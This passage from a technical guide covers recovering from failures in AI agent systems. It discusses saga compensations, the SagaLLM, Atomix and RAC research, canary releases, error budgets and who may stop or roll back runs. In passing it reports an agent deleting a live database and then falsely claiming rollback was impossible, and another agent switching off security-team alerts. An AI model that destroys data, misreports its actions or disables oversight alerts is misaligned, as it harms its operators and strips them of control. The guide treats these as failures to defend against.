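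The agent also produced a confession that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment." The confession drew much of the attention, but a model generated it in the same way as the false claim about rollback, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. An operator should find out what can be recovered by checking the platform's backups and asking its support staff, and ideally by practicing a restore before anything goes wrong. Lemkin didn't say in his posts how old the restored copy was, so it is unclear how much recent work he lost.

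Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code (Fortune, 2025). The separation probably matters most, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it. Lemkin told Fortune that these were good steps on a long journey.

### How a saga works

Snapshots cover only data the operator controls. To undo a job that also involves a bank and a supplier, the operator needs a compensating action for each step.

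A sequence of steps with a compensation for each is called a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, trace the idea to a 1987 paper by the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A long database transaction may lock records and make other users wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem divided long transactions into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ. If step j fails, the system has completed T₁ to Tⱼ₋₁ and undoes them in reverse:

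T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The alternative is two-phase commit, in which every participant first guarantees that it can complete its step, and then all of them complete together. Chang and Geng note that this gives stronger consistency but takes more coordination and can leave agents blocked while the outcome is uncertain. Every participant must also support it, and most outside services don't.

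For the purchasing agent, a saga might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place purchase order 731 for 450 units | Cancel purchase order 731 |
| 2 | Add 450 units to expected deliveries | Subtract 450 units |
| 3 | Pay the supplier a $900 deposit | Request a refund of that payment |
| 4 | E-mail the supplier about delivery | None |

If the bank rejects the deposit, the system subtracts the 450 units and cancels the order. The supplier never gets the e-mail, because the irreversible action comes last.

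A system should record the compensation, the step that undoes an action, before it acts. If it placed an order first and crashed before recording the compensation, it would have no instruction to cancel the order. Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, which documents a tool for running long jobs reliably, shows this with a travel agent. The program adds "cancel hotel" to a list before it books the hotel, using a booking number it already has. The list may therefore include a booking that never went through, so a cancellation has to succeed harmlessly when there is nothing to cancel.

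**Compensations should run in reverse order** because later steps often depend on earlier ones. When steps run at the same time, "reverse order" is ambiguous, since the step that starts first may finish last. Cloudflare, which sells internet infrastructure, reverses the order in which steps started. *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, by Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, explains that this order stays predictable when completion times vary.

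In Cloudflare's example of a transfer from Bank A to Bank B, each request carries an idempotency key, which makes retries safe by letting the bank recognize a repeated request. The debit and its refund have different keys. If they shared one, Bank A could mistake the refund for a repeat of the debit and ignore it.

A step can also fail after it has taken effect. As Kavitha and colleagues warn, a payment provider may charge a card and then fail to return the charge's number. Cloudflare therefore also runs the failed step's compensation, if it has one.

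Their sample code shows how hard this case is to handle. The compensation for the credit at Bank B does nothing if the step returned no result, so if Bank B credited the account but its reply was lost, the sender would get a refund and the recipient would keep the money. The compensation for Bank A has the opposite fault, because it refunds the sender without checking that the debit went through. A safer version would first ask each bank whether it had processed a payment under that reference.

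Both tools start a rollback only after certain errors. Cloudflare starts one when the whole job is about to fail, and Restate's example starts one after an error that a retry cannot fix. If a run pays the wrong amount without raising an error, it ends normally and neither tool undoes the payment. The system should keep the recorded compensations after the run ends so that an operator who finds the mistake later can use them.

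### When a compensation fails

Suppose the agent has paid the $900 deposit, the e-mail step fails, and the supplier's payment system then rejects every refund request. Cloudflare retries a failed compensation. One of its examples allows ten retries, with a first delay of 30 seconds and longer delays after that. If each delay is twice the last, they add up to about eight and a half hours.

If the retries also fail, Cloudflare marks the rollback as failed and does not run the remaining compensations. In this saga the refund is the first compensation, so if it failed, the warehouse would still expect 450 units and the supplier would still send them. For comparison, Kavitha and colleagues show a hand-written version that alerts the on-call engineer and continues with the next compensation.

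Continuing the rollback is better when the compensations don't depend on each other. For example, canceling the order is still worthwhile if the refund is late. If continuing would make the records wrong, it is better to stop. If the supplier has already shipped the goods and refuses to cancel, subtracting the 450 units from expected deliveries would leave the warehouse unprepared for the delivery. Completing the purchase and selling the goods may be cheaper.

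A person has to make that decision, and needs a list of what the run did, what the system has undone and what remains, with the supplier's and the bank's references. With only a "rollback failed" message, staff would have to work this out from the trace. Mohammadi and colleagues label each action in an abandoned job as clean, leaked or unresolved, where "leaked" means that an irreversible action has already taken effect.

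Compensations also cost money. If a run has reached its spending limit, its ledger may block the model calls or paid services that a compensation needs. The operator should keep a small separate budget for cleanup, with its own limit.

### Where agents differ from fixed programs

Duplicate checks work only if they can match a repeated request to the original. Cloudflare builds its idempotency keys from a transfer's number and the name of the step, so code with fixed steps produces the same key every time. A restarted agent may produce a different key, as in the earlier case of ten invoices combined into one transfer.

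The payment tool can prevent this by building the key from the thing that should happen only once:

key = supplier number + invoice number + "payment"

The tool refuses any transfer that includes an invoice it has already paid, regardless of the amount or how the invoices are grouped. Installments also need a part number. The model should have no influence over the key, because it could generate a different one on the second attempt.

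The program can also record the model's responses and reuse them after a crash, so that the agent repeats its earlier choices and the original keys still match. Restate's example wraps its model calls to do this. Reusing a response doesn't help if the model's choice was the mistake, because the agent will repeat it.

An agent's memory can also disagree with the repaired data. If staff correct a stock count from 28 to 470 but the agent's history still contains 50, the agent may write 50 again when it resumes. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved state from which the run can continue, can make the agent repeat a payment, because a checkpoint from before the payment has no record of it.

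Other agents may have acted on the bad value. If a purchasing agent reads the wrong count at 09:30 and orders 450 units that the shop doesn't need, correcting the count won't cancel the order, and neither will reverting the faulty agent's model or instructions. The operator has to find every run that read the count between 09:20 and 10:00, check what it would have done with the right value, and compensate for the difference. Many traces record what a run changed but not everything it read, so this search may be impossible.

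The number of affected runs can grow quickly. If three runs read the bad value, and three more read the results of each of those, for three levels in all, staff have to check 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 runs. They also have to find the original mistake, and TrajAD, the detector trained to locate faulty steps, missed the exact step nearly half the time.

### SagaLLM

SagaLLM gives much of this work to language models. A person approves a plan, such as a trip with flights, hotels and trains. A model then generates a program to carry it out, with one agent to perform each step and another to undo it. A separate validation agent checks every result before the system accepts it. When a step fails, SagaLLM uses a record of the dependencies between steps to find the smallest set of steps it has to undo.

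SagaLLM records a step's compensation after accepting the step's result, later than Restate does. A crash after it accepts a booking but before it records the compensation could leave the booking with no instruction to cancel it.

Chang and Geng tested the idea in March 2025 on four scheduling problems. In one, friends had to collect people, clothes and a gift before a wedding, and an accident at 1:00 p.m. tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1, working without SagaLLM, generated a new plan that had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A payment agent that lost track of its completed actions in this way could pay an invoice twice.

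The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng say only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. They mostly discuss individual schedules and give no success rates over repeated trials. The tests involved no real bookings, so they could not show whether a generated compensation would cancel one.

An earlier version of the SagaLLM paper acknowledges that the system relaxes isolation, the property that hides unfinished changes from other agents. An agent can therefore act on a booking that SagaLLM later cancels, and the cancellation won't undo what that agent did. Chang and Geng leave formal checking of the generated compensations to future work.

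### Atomix

Atomix tries to prevent irreversible actions from taking effect too early. A developer writes an adapter for each tool, which states what data a call affects and whether the company can reverse or delay it. A job then goes through these stages:

1. Reversible calls run at once, and Atomix stores their compensations. Irreversible calls wait, and the agent receives a message that the call is in a queue.
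2. When the agent finishes a phase of work, the orchestrating program seals the transaction, after which nothing can join it.
3. Atomix checks that all earlier work on the same data has finished and that nothing the agent read has changed since.
4. If the checks succeed, Atomix releases the waiting calls. If the data has changed or the job has failed, it discards the waiting calls and compensates for the others in reverse order.

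To check for earlier work, Atomix gives each transaction a number, e. For each piece of data, r, it keeps a counter called a frontier, which rises as earlier transactions finish. A transaction can proceed only when, for every r that it read or changed:

frontier(r) ≥ e

If transaction 7 read the stock count, it waits for any unfinished earlier transaction that involves the count. Work on other products continues.

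Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on customer-service tasks for an online shop, using GPT-4.1 and deliberately causing some tool calls to fail. In a separate test, they used a workflow that ended in an e-mail. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for abandoning the job and counted the e-mails that were sent anyway.

| Method | Clean completion, 10% of calls faulty | Clean completion, 30% of calls faulty | Invalid e-mails sent, of 500 |
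|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga compensations | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Each completion rate comes from 30 tasks. Atomix and checkpoints performed about equally well, with 17 and 16 successes at the higher fault rate. A larger test of 114 trials at the lower fault rate also found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.50). The two methods differed in the e-mail test, because an agent that restarts from a checkpoint may send its e-mail again.

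Atomix helped most when a tool completed its action but the reply got lost. When this was the only fault, at a 10 percent rate, Atomix completed 63 percent of tasks cleanly, compared with 30 percent without protection. When the only fault was duplicate delivery, the unprotected system did slightly better, with 73 percent to Atomix's 67 percent, though 30 tasks are too few to confirm that difference.

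In a companion test, all the methods delivered the 500 valid e-mails, so Atomix didn't stop the invalid ones by blocking everything. Two older designs that also hold messages back sent no invalid e-mails either. Mohammadi and colleagues report that those designs need 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. They wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the results compare designs, not commercial products.

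Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately labeled the e-mail tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. When adapters left out some of the data a call affects, 66 of 200 trials ended with conflicting changes. Atomix also doesn't protect agents that call a tool without going through an adapter.

Some harm remains possible even with correct labels. Outsiders can see a reversible action, such as a hotel booking, before Atomix cancels it. If a job ends with two irreversible payments and the second fails, the first has already gone through. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is right, so it would release the payment for 120 units as soon as the rest of the job finished, unless the operator added a check against the delivery record. The prototype runs in a single process, so a company with agents on many machines would need a version that doesn't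 exist yet.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, add a saga to existing agents without changing the agents' code. RAC intercepts every tool call and writes a pending log entry before the call runs. If the call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to undo the completed calls in reverse order. It then adds a summary to the agent's history so that the agent doesn't continue as if, for example, canceled bookings still existed.

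RAC looks for compensations in the developer's settings or the tool's description. If neither contains one, it uses a model to choose one, which brings back some of the risk that a fixed procedure should avoid.

In customer-service tests, RAC succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of tasks. An ordinary agent succeeded in 82 to 90 percent of airline and retail tasks and 45 percent of telecom tasks. These tests count handing a difficult case to a person as a success. In the telecom tests, RAC actually completed 99 percent of the work, compared with 2 percent for SagaLLM and 1 percent for the ordinary agent. But it used 176,000 tokens per task, more than three times as many as the ordinary agent.

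On five planning problems whose instructions listed the possible failures, the ordinary agent succeeded every time. Perera and colleagues then wrote three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Failure | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
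| Machines stop permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the best test of compensation because the agent has to cancel two completed bookings. RAC logged 15 compensations on it, although each run needed only two. No system solved it in three attempts with the more advanced GPT-5.4. The ordinary agents handled the permanent machine failures with GPT-5.4, so RAC's advantage on those failures depended on the weaker model. Three attempts per problem are too few to estimate success rates.

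The full paper says RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than existing methods in time and tokens, but the conference abstract says "10X or more." SagaLLM used between 1.7 and 26 times as many tokens as RAC on the five problems with listed failures, but RAC used twice as many as SagaLLM on the flight problem. The comparison is also uncertain because SagaLLM's published code did not run properly, and Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after its developers did not reply.

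The tests also showed that undoing changes can itself run out of control. In one trial without limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as changing nothing. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" and would otherwise raise an error every time. But RAC treats e-mail the same way, so it could report a complete rollback after an agent had sent 50 customers the wrong price. An operator can avoid this by listing the irreversible tools and requiring approval for each use. RAC also stops at the first compensation that fails, as Cloudflare does.

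When RAC does roll back, it undoes everything in the run. That suits booking a trip, where a hotel is useless without the flight. In the invoice run, if the seventh of ten payments failed permanently, RAC would try to cancel the six correct ones. The company should make each invoice its own saga, so that one failed payment doesn't make RAC cancel the others.

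## Releasing and withdrawing versions of an agent system

Repairing data does little good if the version that damaged it is still running. The operator also needs a way to return the agent system to a version that worked, and to limit how many jobs a new version handles before its results are known.

### What makes up a version

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines an agent by its prompt, its tools, its model (with the model's settings) and the logic that controls its steps. For a system that can change live data, that list is too short. Besides the program code, a version should cover at least seven parts:

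| Part | In the invoice system | Possible result of reverting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An exact model name and its settings | The old model handles the new instructions badly |
| Prompts | Instructions for each agent | The old instructions name a tool that no longer exists |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and data formats | The agents misread the old format |
| Permissions | Which agent may pay, and how much | The matching agent regains access to payments |
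| Memory format | Saved notes about each supplier | The agents can't read notes saved since the release |
| Limits | $4 and 30 model calls per run | Healthy runs stop because the new model costs more |
| Detector thresholds | An alarm above 205,000 tokens | False alarms or missed faults, because the baseline has shifted |

If two versions differ in all seven parts, there are 2⁷, or 128, ways to combine them. The operator has probably tested two.

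Restoring an old version of one part of a system can break it if another part has changed. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a data source that silently switched from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75). If an operator responded by changing a threshold in the prompt from 70 to 0.7, then later reverted the prompt for some other reason, every reading would fall below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its models since Claude 4.7 reject requests with a non-default temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Every call may therefore fail if an operator restores an old settings file but keeps the new model.

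In 2026, Anthropic had trouble with a combination of changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, after internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On March 26 it released a change with a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added an instruction to write less, which hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes," as Anthropic put it. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company did not finish reversing or fixing all three until April 20.

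It is therefore safest to revert the whole version. The operator can give each tested combination of parts one number, record that number in every trace, and switch all the parts together. Reverting a whole version also removes any unrelated improvements in the same release, which is a good reason to keep releases small.

### Knight Capital

The most expensive example of a partial reversal predates AI agents. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million after a faulty release on August 1, 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

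Knight's order router, a program that ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop if it ran. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

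In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. Staff copied the code to the servers over several days, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work. Copying the code in stages was not a canary release, because no live orders used the new code until August 1.

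From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping.

While the router was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the old code, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

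Several lessons from Knight apply to agent systems. Each machine should report its version number, and the system should not start a run on any machine with the wrong version. Operators should delete disused tools, because a model may call any tool on its list. A check outside the agents should compare the system's inputs with its outputs. Knight had no such check to compare 212 incoming orders with millions of outgoing ones. In the invoice system, a similar check would block a thirteenth payment for twelve invoices. Limits must also be able to stop the activity they apply to. The account that collected Knight's unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop the router.

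One test order could have revealed the eighth server's error, because the server made it every time it received the flag. An agent may handle the same invoice correctly 24 times and wrongly the next, so a single test could miss the error. Knight could also have returned to its exact earlier state by restoring the old code and rejecting orders for the new program. An agent's operator may be unable to do this if the old model is no longer available.

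### From replay to full release

A new version can go through five stages, each with more access to live data:

| Stage | What the new version may do | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Work on recorded jobs with copies of the tools | Situations missing from the recordings |
| Trial without write access | Work on current jobs and propose changes | Whatever happens after a real change |
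| Trial with approval | Make changes that a clerk approves one by one | Errors that the clerk overlooks |
| Canary release | Handle a small share of jobs alone | Small increases in the failure rate |
| Gradual extension | Handle a growing share | Rare failures and late complaints |

In a replay, the operator has to compare results instead of wording. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), on industrial control, recommends replaying recorded faults at every update and accepting the update only if a separate checking program approves the results. It also recommends testing the output format, because a new model is more likely to break the format than to reason worse. Scoring format, citations and instruction-following separately also helps. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), the same additions to a prompt improved some of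 these and worsened others, and a single average could have hidden the losses.

Replay needs working copies of the tools as well as old results, because the recording has no answer if the new version searches for a record that the old one never requested. The test set also has to be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) used 25 prompts in an exploratory comparison of Claude models. A version that fails 4 percent of the time would pass all 25 tests about 36 percent of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

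The operator can try a new version without write access by sending it a copy of each live job and discarding or storing its output. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that test traffic in a billing system can lead to real charges on customers' cards. The trial version of the payment agent should therefore have a tool that only records proposed payments, which the operator can compare with the payments the live version made. Each copied job adds about a dollar in model costs. The trial also can't show how the agent would respond if the bank rejected a payment.

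*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a live canary may be enough for an agent that only summarizes text, but a trial mode or case-by-case approval may be better for an agent that changes records. The payment agent changes records, so it should go through the approval stage before its canary.

A canary release limits the damage a faulty version can do by sending it only a small share of the traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions at 1 to 5 percent. In Google's example, a version that fails 20 percent of requests receives 5 percent of the traffic and adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate. An increase that small is hard to see in the overall figures, so the operator has to count each version's failures separately.

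For jobs with several steps, Google advises keeping each job within one group from start to finish. In the invoice system, keeping each supplier in one group would also be better, because agents may read notes that other agents left the week before.

Long jobs also make it harder to switch versions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic updated its multi-agent research system while agents were partway through their work. Anthropic kept both the old and new versions running and moved traffic over gradually, so that runs could finish on the version they had started with.

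The operator should set the conditions for withdrawing the canary before it starts, because a team that wants to release a new feature can usually find a reason to dismiss a few bad results. For the invoice system, a single payment to the wrong account could be enough to withdraw it. Other conditions could be a certain number of failures in the first 200 runs, or an average cost 50 percent above the old version's. If someone edits a prompt during the canary, that creates a new version and the count starts again.

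Withdrawal also needs testing. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which concerns robots, points out that if the program managing a canary crashes, the trial version can stay active after the canary ends. Its solution is to restore the old version before reporting the error. If the new version saves notes in a new format, the operator should first release an update that lets the old version read both formats. Withdrawing a version doesn't undo its payments or e-mails, so staff still have to find every run it handled and repair the results.

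### How many runs a canary needs

Suppose the old version fails 2 percent of the time and the new one fails 4 percent. The operator wants no more than a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference between equally good versions (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately:

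n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are set by the chosen significance level and power. Here n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs in each group. An operator who tests only for a worse version needs about 900 per group.

The size of the difference matters far more than any other choice:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed in each group |
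|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |
| 7% | 29% | about 45 |

The last row matches an example from Bhardwaj, in which a provider silently updates a model and an agent's accuracy falls from 93 to 71 percent. He gives no source, but testing would easily detect a fall of that size.

With only 200 runs in each group, the operator would notice a doubling of the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent about 22 percent of the time. Detection improves if the old version handles thousands of checked runs in the same period, which firmly establishes its 2 percent rate. The operator could then withdraw the new version after eight failures in 200 runs. This rule would wrongly withdraw about 5 percent of versions that are as good as the old one. It would catch 55 percent of versions that fail 4 percent of the time, and over 99 percent of those that fail 10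 percent of the time. A 200-run canary is a good first stage for finding serious faults, but passing it is only weak evidence that a version has no small ones.

A second stage of 1,000 runs works much better. With a limit of 29 failures, it would catch about 97 percent of versions that fail 4 percent of the time and wrongly withdraw about 3 percent of versions that are as good as the current one.

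At 10,000 runs a day, a 5 percent canary handles 500 runs a day and takes a little over two days to reach 1,140. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends watching a canary for 24 to 48 hours, which would be slightly too short here. Someone also has to work out which runs failed. Checking 2,280 runs at three minutes each takes 114 hours and costs $4,560 at $40 an hour, about twice what the runs cost.

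Replay can reduce the number of jobs needed because both versions handle the same ones. In the best case, where the new version fails on every job that the old one does, plus another 2 percent, about 400 recorded jobs would be enough. Most of the advantage disappears when the failures occur on different jobs in each run.

The two groups should also run at the same time. Google advises against comparing results before and after a release, because Mondays differ from weekends even when the version stays the same. It also recommends running only one canary at a time. Overlapping changes make it harder to trace a decline to its cause. Two of Claude Code's three faulty changes, for example, were both live from March 26 to April 7.

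Checking the results every day also creates more opportunities for a "significant" difference to appear by chance, so an operator who withdraws a version at the first one will reject too many good versions. A sequential test avoids this by setting stricter rules for stopping early. Bhardwaj reports that a tool using such a test cut the number of trials needed by 78 percent, in an evaluation of 7,605 trials across three types of job. The tool returns "inconclusive" when the evidence is too weak for a verdict. These results come from the tool's own developer, and the saving will be smaller when the versions perform similarly.

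He also proposes comparing patterns in the traces, such as which tools an agent uses. In his experiments, this detected 86 percent of changes in behavior, while counting passes and failures detected none. But a change in behavior may be an improvement, so an operator can use this method to decide where to look but not whether to withdraw a version.

### Cost per successful run

The same trial can compare costs. The operator adds up what each group spent and divides by its successful runs. Suppose the new version costs 80 cents per run instead of a dollar, but fails twice as often:

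| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Failures | 23 | 46 |
| Model costs | $1,140 | $912 |
| Model costs per success | $1.02 | $0.83 |
| Repairs at $20 per failure | $460 | $920 |
| Full cost per success | $1.43 | $1.67 |

The new version saves 18 percent on model costs, but it costs 17 percent more overall once the company pays a clerk to repair each failure. The two versions cost the same overall when a repair costs about $9.

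A team will also detect the saving long before it detects the failures. If the cost of individual runs has a standard deviation of 50 cents, 200 runs in each group are enough to measure the 20-cent difference to within about 10 cents either way. The team could then have good evidence that the new version is cheaper but almost none about whether it fails more often.

Prompt caching can distort the comparison in the other direction, making a canary look more expensive than it would be at full scale. When the canary has few runs, its shared instructions may be missing from the cache more often. Comparing costs again after the canary's share has grown would show whether this happened.

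### When the error budget runs out

Suppose the company has set a success target of 97 percent, since the old version's 2 percent failure rate would miss the 99 percent target used earlier. At 10,000 runs a day, the error budget for four weeks is 3 percent of 280,000, or 8,400 failures. The old version uses 5,600 of these, which leaves 2,800. If the company gave every job to a new version with a 4 percent failure rate, the extra 200 failures a day would use up the remainder in 14 days. A canary release that gave the new version 5 percent of jobs would add only ten failures a day.

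Google has published a model policy for what happens when the budget is gone. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, wrote it for an imaginary game service:

- If the service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, including changes to data, until the service meets its target again. Urgent bug fixes and security fixes are exempt.
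- If one incident uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget, the team must investigate it and give at least one repair of its cause the highest priority.
- If the failures came from a company-wide network problem or from users outside the target's scope, the team may continue to work on new features.

Changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, according to the policy, which is why it halts releases. For agents, "all changes" should include prompt edits, new permissions and model switches, because each can affect results as much as new code can.

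Google Cloud (2018) points out that under a strict freeze, an outage that uses up a month's error budget in one day would block releases for a month, which may be unacceptable. It suggests that the team should at least release far less often. It also suggests waiting until about 20 percent of the budget has recovered, so that a minor fault doesn't immediately start another freeze.

The policy assumes that the team controls its changes and can count its failures, but neither is certain with agents. Some model names point to whatever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI moved the name "chat-latest" to a newer model on October 7, 2026, so an agent that used the name would have changed even during a freeze. Using a model name that refers to one fixed version prevents this.

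Failures are harder to count. Thurgood's policy requires the team to work on reliability if misclassified errors have hidden a missed target, and agents produce many such errors because a wrong payment can return a normal status code. As before, a clerk's check of 200 runs is too small to show whether the system is meeting its target, so the company can't tell whether to halt releases. Complaints can also arrive weeks later and show that the error budget had run out before the last release.

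A version can also appear to perform better because it passes more jobs to people. If the company doesn't count these transfers as failures, it should set a separate limit on them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* includes the rate of transfers to human staff among the measures to watch during a release.

A gradual response makes more sense than a single threshold when a target depends on sampled checks. If the estimate reaches 3 percent, the company could slow releases and check more runs, then halt releases if the larger sample confirms the result. Wrong payments are rarer and more harmful, so the company could halt releases after one confirmed case.

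### When the old model disappears

A company cannot roll back to a version, even a complete and tested one, if its model no longer exists. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic gave developers its minimum 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, after which requests to the model return an error. If a company moves its invoice system from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 on December 15, it can return to the old version for only 38 days, so it cannot roll back if it discovers a fault in February.

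OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which it scheduled to shut down on December 11, 2026. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and did not explain the shorter period.

Other parts of a version can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder, its evaluation tools and the prompts developers had stored on its platform to be shut down on November 30, 2026. An operator should therefore keep its own copies of prompts, tool definitions and test jobs.

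Sixty days may be too short for a small company to test a replacement. A company with 1,000 runs a week would need about 23 weeks to put 1,140 runs through a 5 percent canary. Giving the new version half the work would cut this to a little over two weeks but expose ten times as many jobs to its faults each week. Replay and trials without write access matter more here because they can start at once and don't put live data at risk.

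A model's retirement can also fall during a release freeze. Thurgood's policy exempts only urgent and security fixes, so the company should add an exemption for replacing a model that is about to be retired. Otherwise the freeze would keep the system on its old model until every call failed.

The company can prepare a second rollback option by testing two replacements for Opus 4.5. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 and says it won't retire Opus 4.8 before May 28, 2027, so the company can run Opus 5.5 and keep a complete version of the system built around Opus 4.8 in reserve. Opus 4.5 may also remain available on Amazon's Bedrock service or the Google-managed service, which set their own retirement dates. But moving to another platform changes the version of the agent system, so the company would need to test Opus 4.5 there as well.

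The payment agent's last fallback should work without any model. Clerks can pay the most urgent invoices by hand while the matching agent's work waits, if the company has kept the necessary staff, access and instructions.

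## Who may raise limits, stop runs and order a rollback

Most of these controls eventually leave a decision to a person. OpenAI's staff, for example, received an early alarm in June 2026 but let the run continue. A company can settle in advance who decides and how quickly. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, the event that triggers a decision, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves.

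### Five decisions and their owners

Stopping a healthy invoice run costs about $20 in a clerk's time, while resuming a faulty one can send money to a stranger. Stopping should therefore need less authority than restarting. For the invoice system, the company might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Owner | Check on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | Any clerk or engineer on duty | None beforehand |
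| Raise a run's limit | Finance controller | The person who wants the run finished makes the request but does not approve it |
| Resume a run | On-call engineer | A clerk first compares the run's payments with the bank's records |
| Restore data | Accounts manager | An engineer first lists the valid changes that the restore would delete |
| Accept a loss | Accounts manager up to $500, finance director above that | The loss still counts against the error budget |

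Someone needs the authority to accept a loss, because recovery can cost more than it brings in. If a supplier won't return an $80 overpayment, two hours of a clerk's time at $40 an hour cost as much as the mistake. Without that authority, staff may keep chasing the money or write it off without recording the failure.

### A one-page procedure

The time allowed for a response depends on how fast the loss grows:

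time allowed = acceptable loss / loss per minute

A payment agent that schedules $1,500 every ten seconds puts $9,000 a minute at risk. If the company accepts a loss of $3,000, it has 20 seconds to stop the agent, so software has to respond first. A loop that wastes $3 a minute takes half an hour to cost $90, which leaves time to call someone.

The procedure below uses the earlier limits. The response times are invented, and a real version would include names and phone numbers.

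| Trigger | First action | Time allowed | Authority | Fallback contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thirteenth payment for twelve invoices | Refuse the payment and stop the run | Immediate | Automatic breaker | On-call engineer, for the follow-up |
| A run reaches $4 or 30 model calls | Pause it and check its progress | 1 hour | Duty clerk | Accounts manager |
| The day's spending reaches $12,000 | Slow new runs and look for a common cause | 30 minutes | On-call engineer | Head of engineering |
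| An anomaly alarm on a run with unsent payments | Hold the payments and check them | 1 hour, or the bank's cutoff if sooner | Duty clerk | Accounts manager |
| A confirmed wrong payment | Block the payment tool for every run and call the bank | 15 minutes | On-call engineer | Finance controller |
| Wrong data in the accounting system | Block the agents' writes, save the evidence and choose a repair | 1 hour | Accounts manager | Finance controller |

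If the first contact hasn't answered after a third of the time allowed, the system should call the fallback contact. The system should never treat a lack of response as approval, so if neither answers, the run stays paused and the payments stay on hold.

The company also needs a copy of this page outside the systems the agents can reach. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's agents switched off alerts meant for the security team, and a contact list on the same chat system as those alerts might have been equally vulnerable.

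### Who should approve a higher limit

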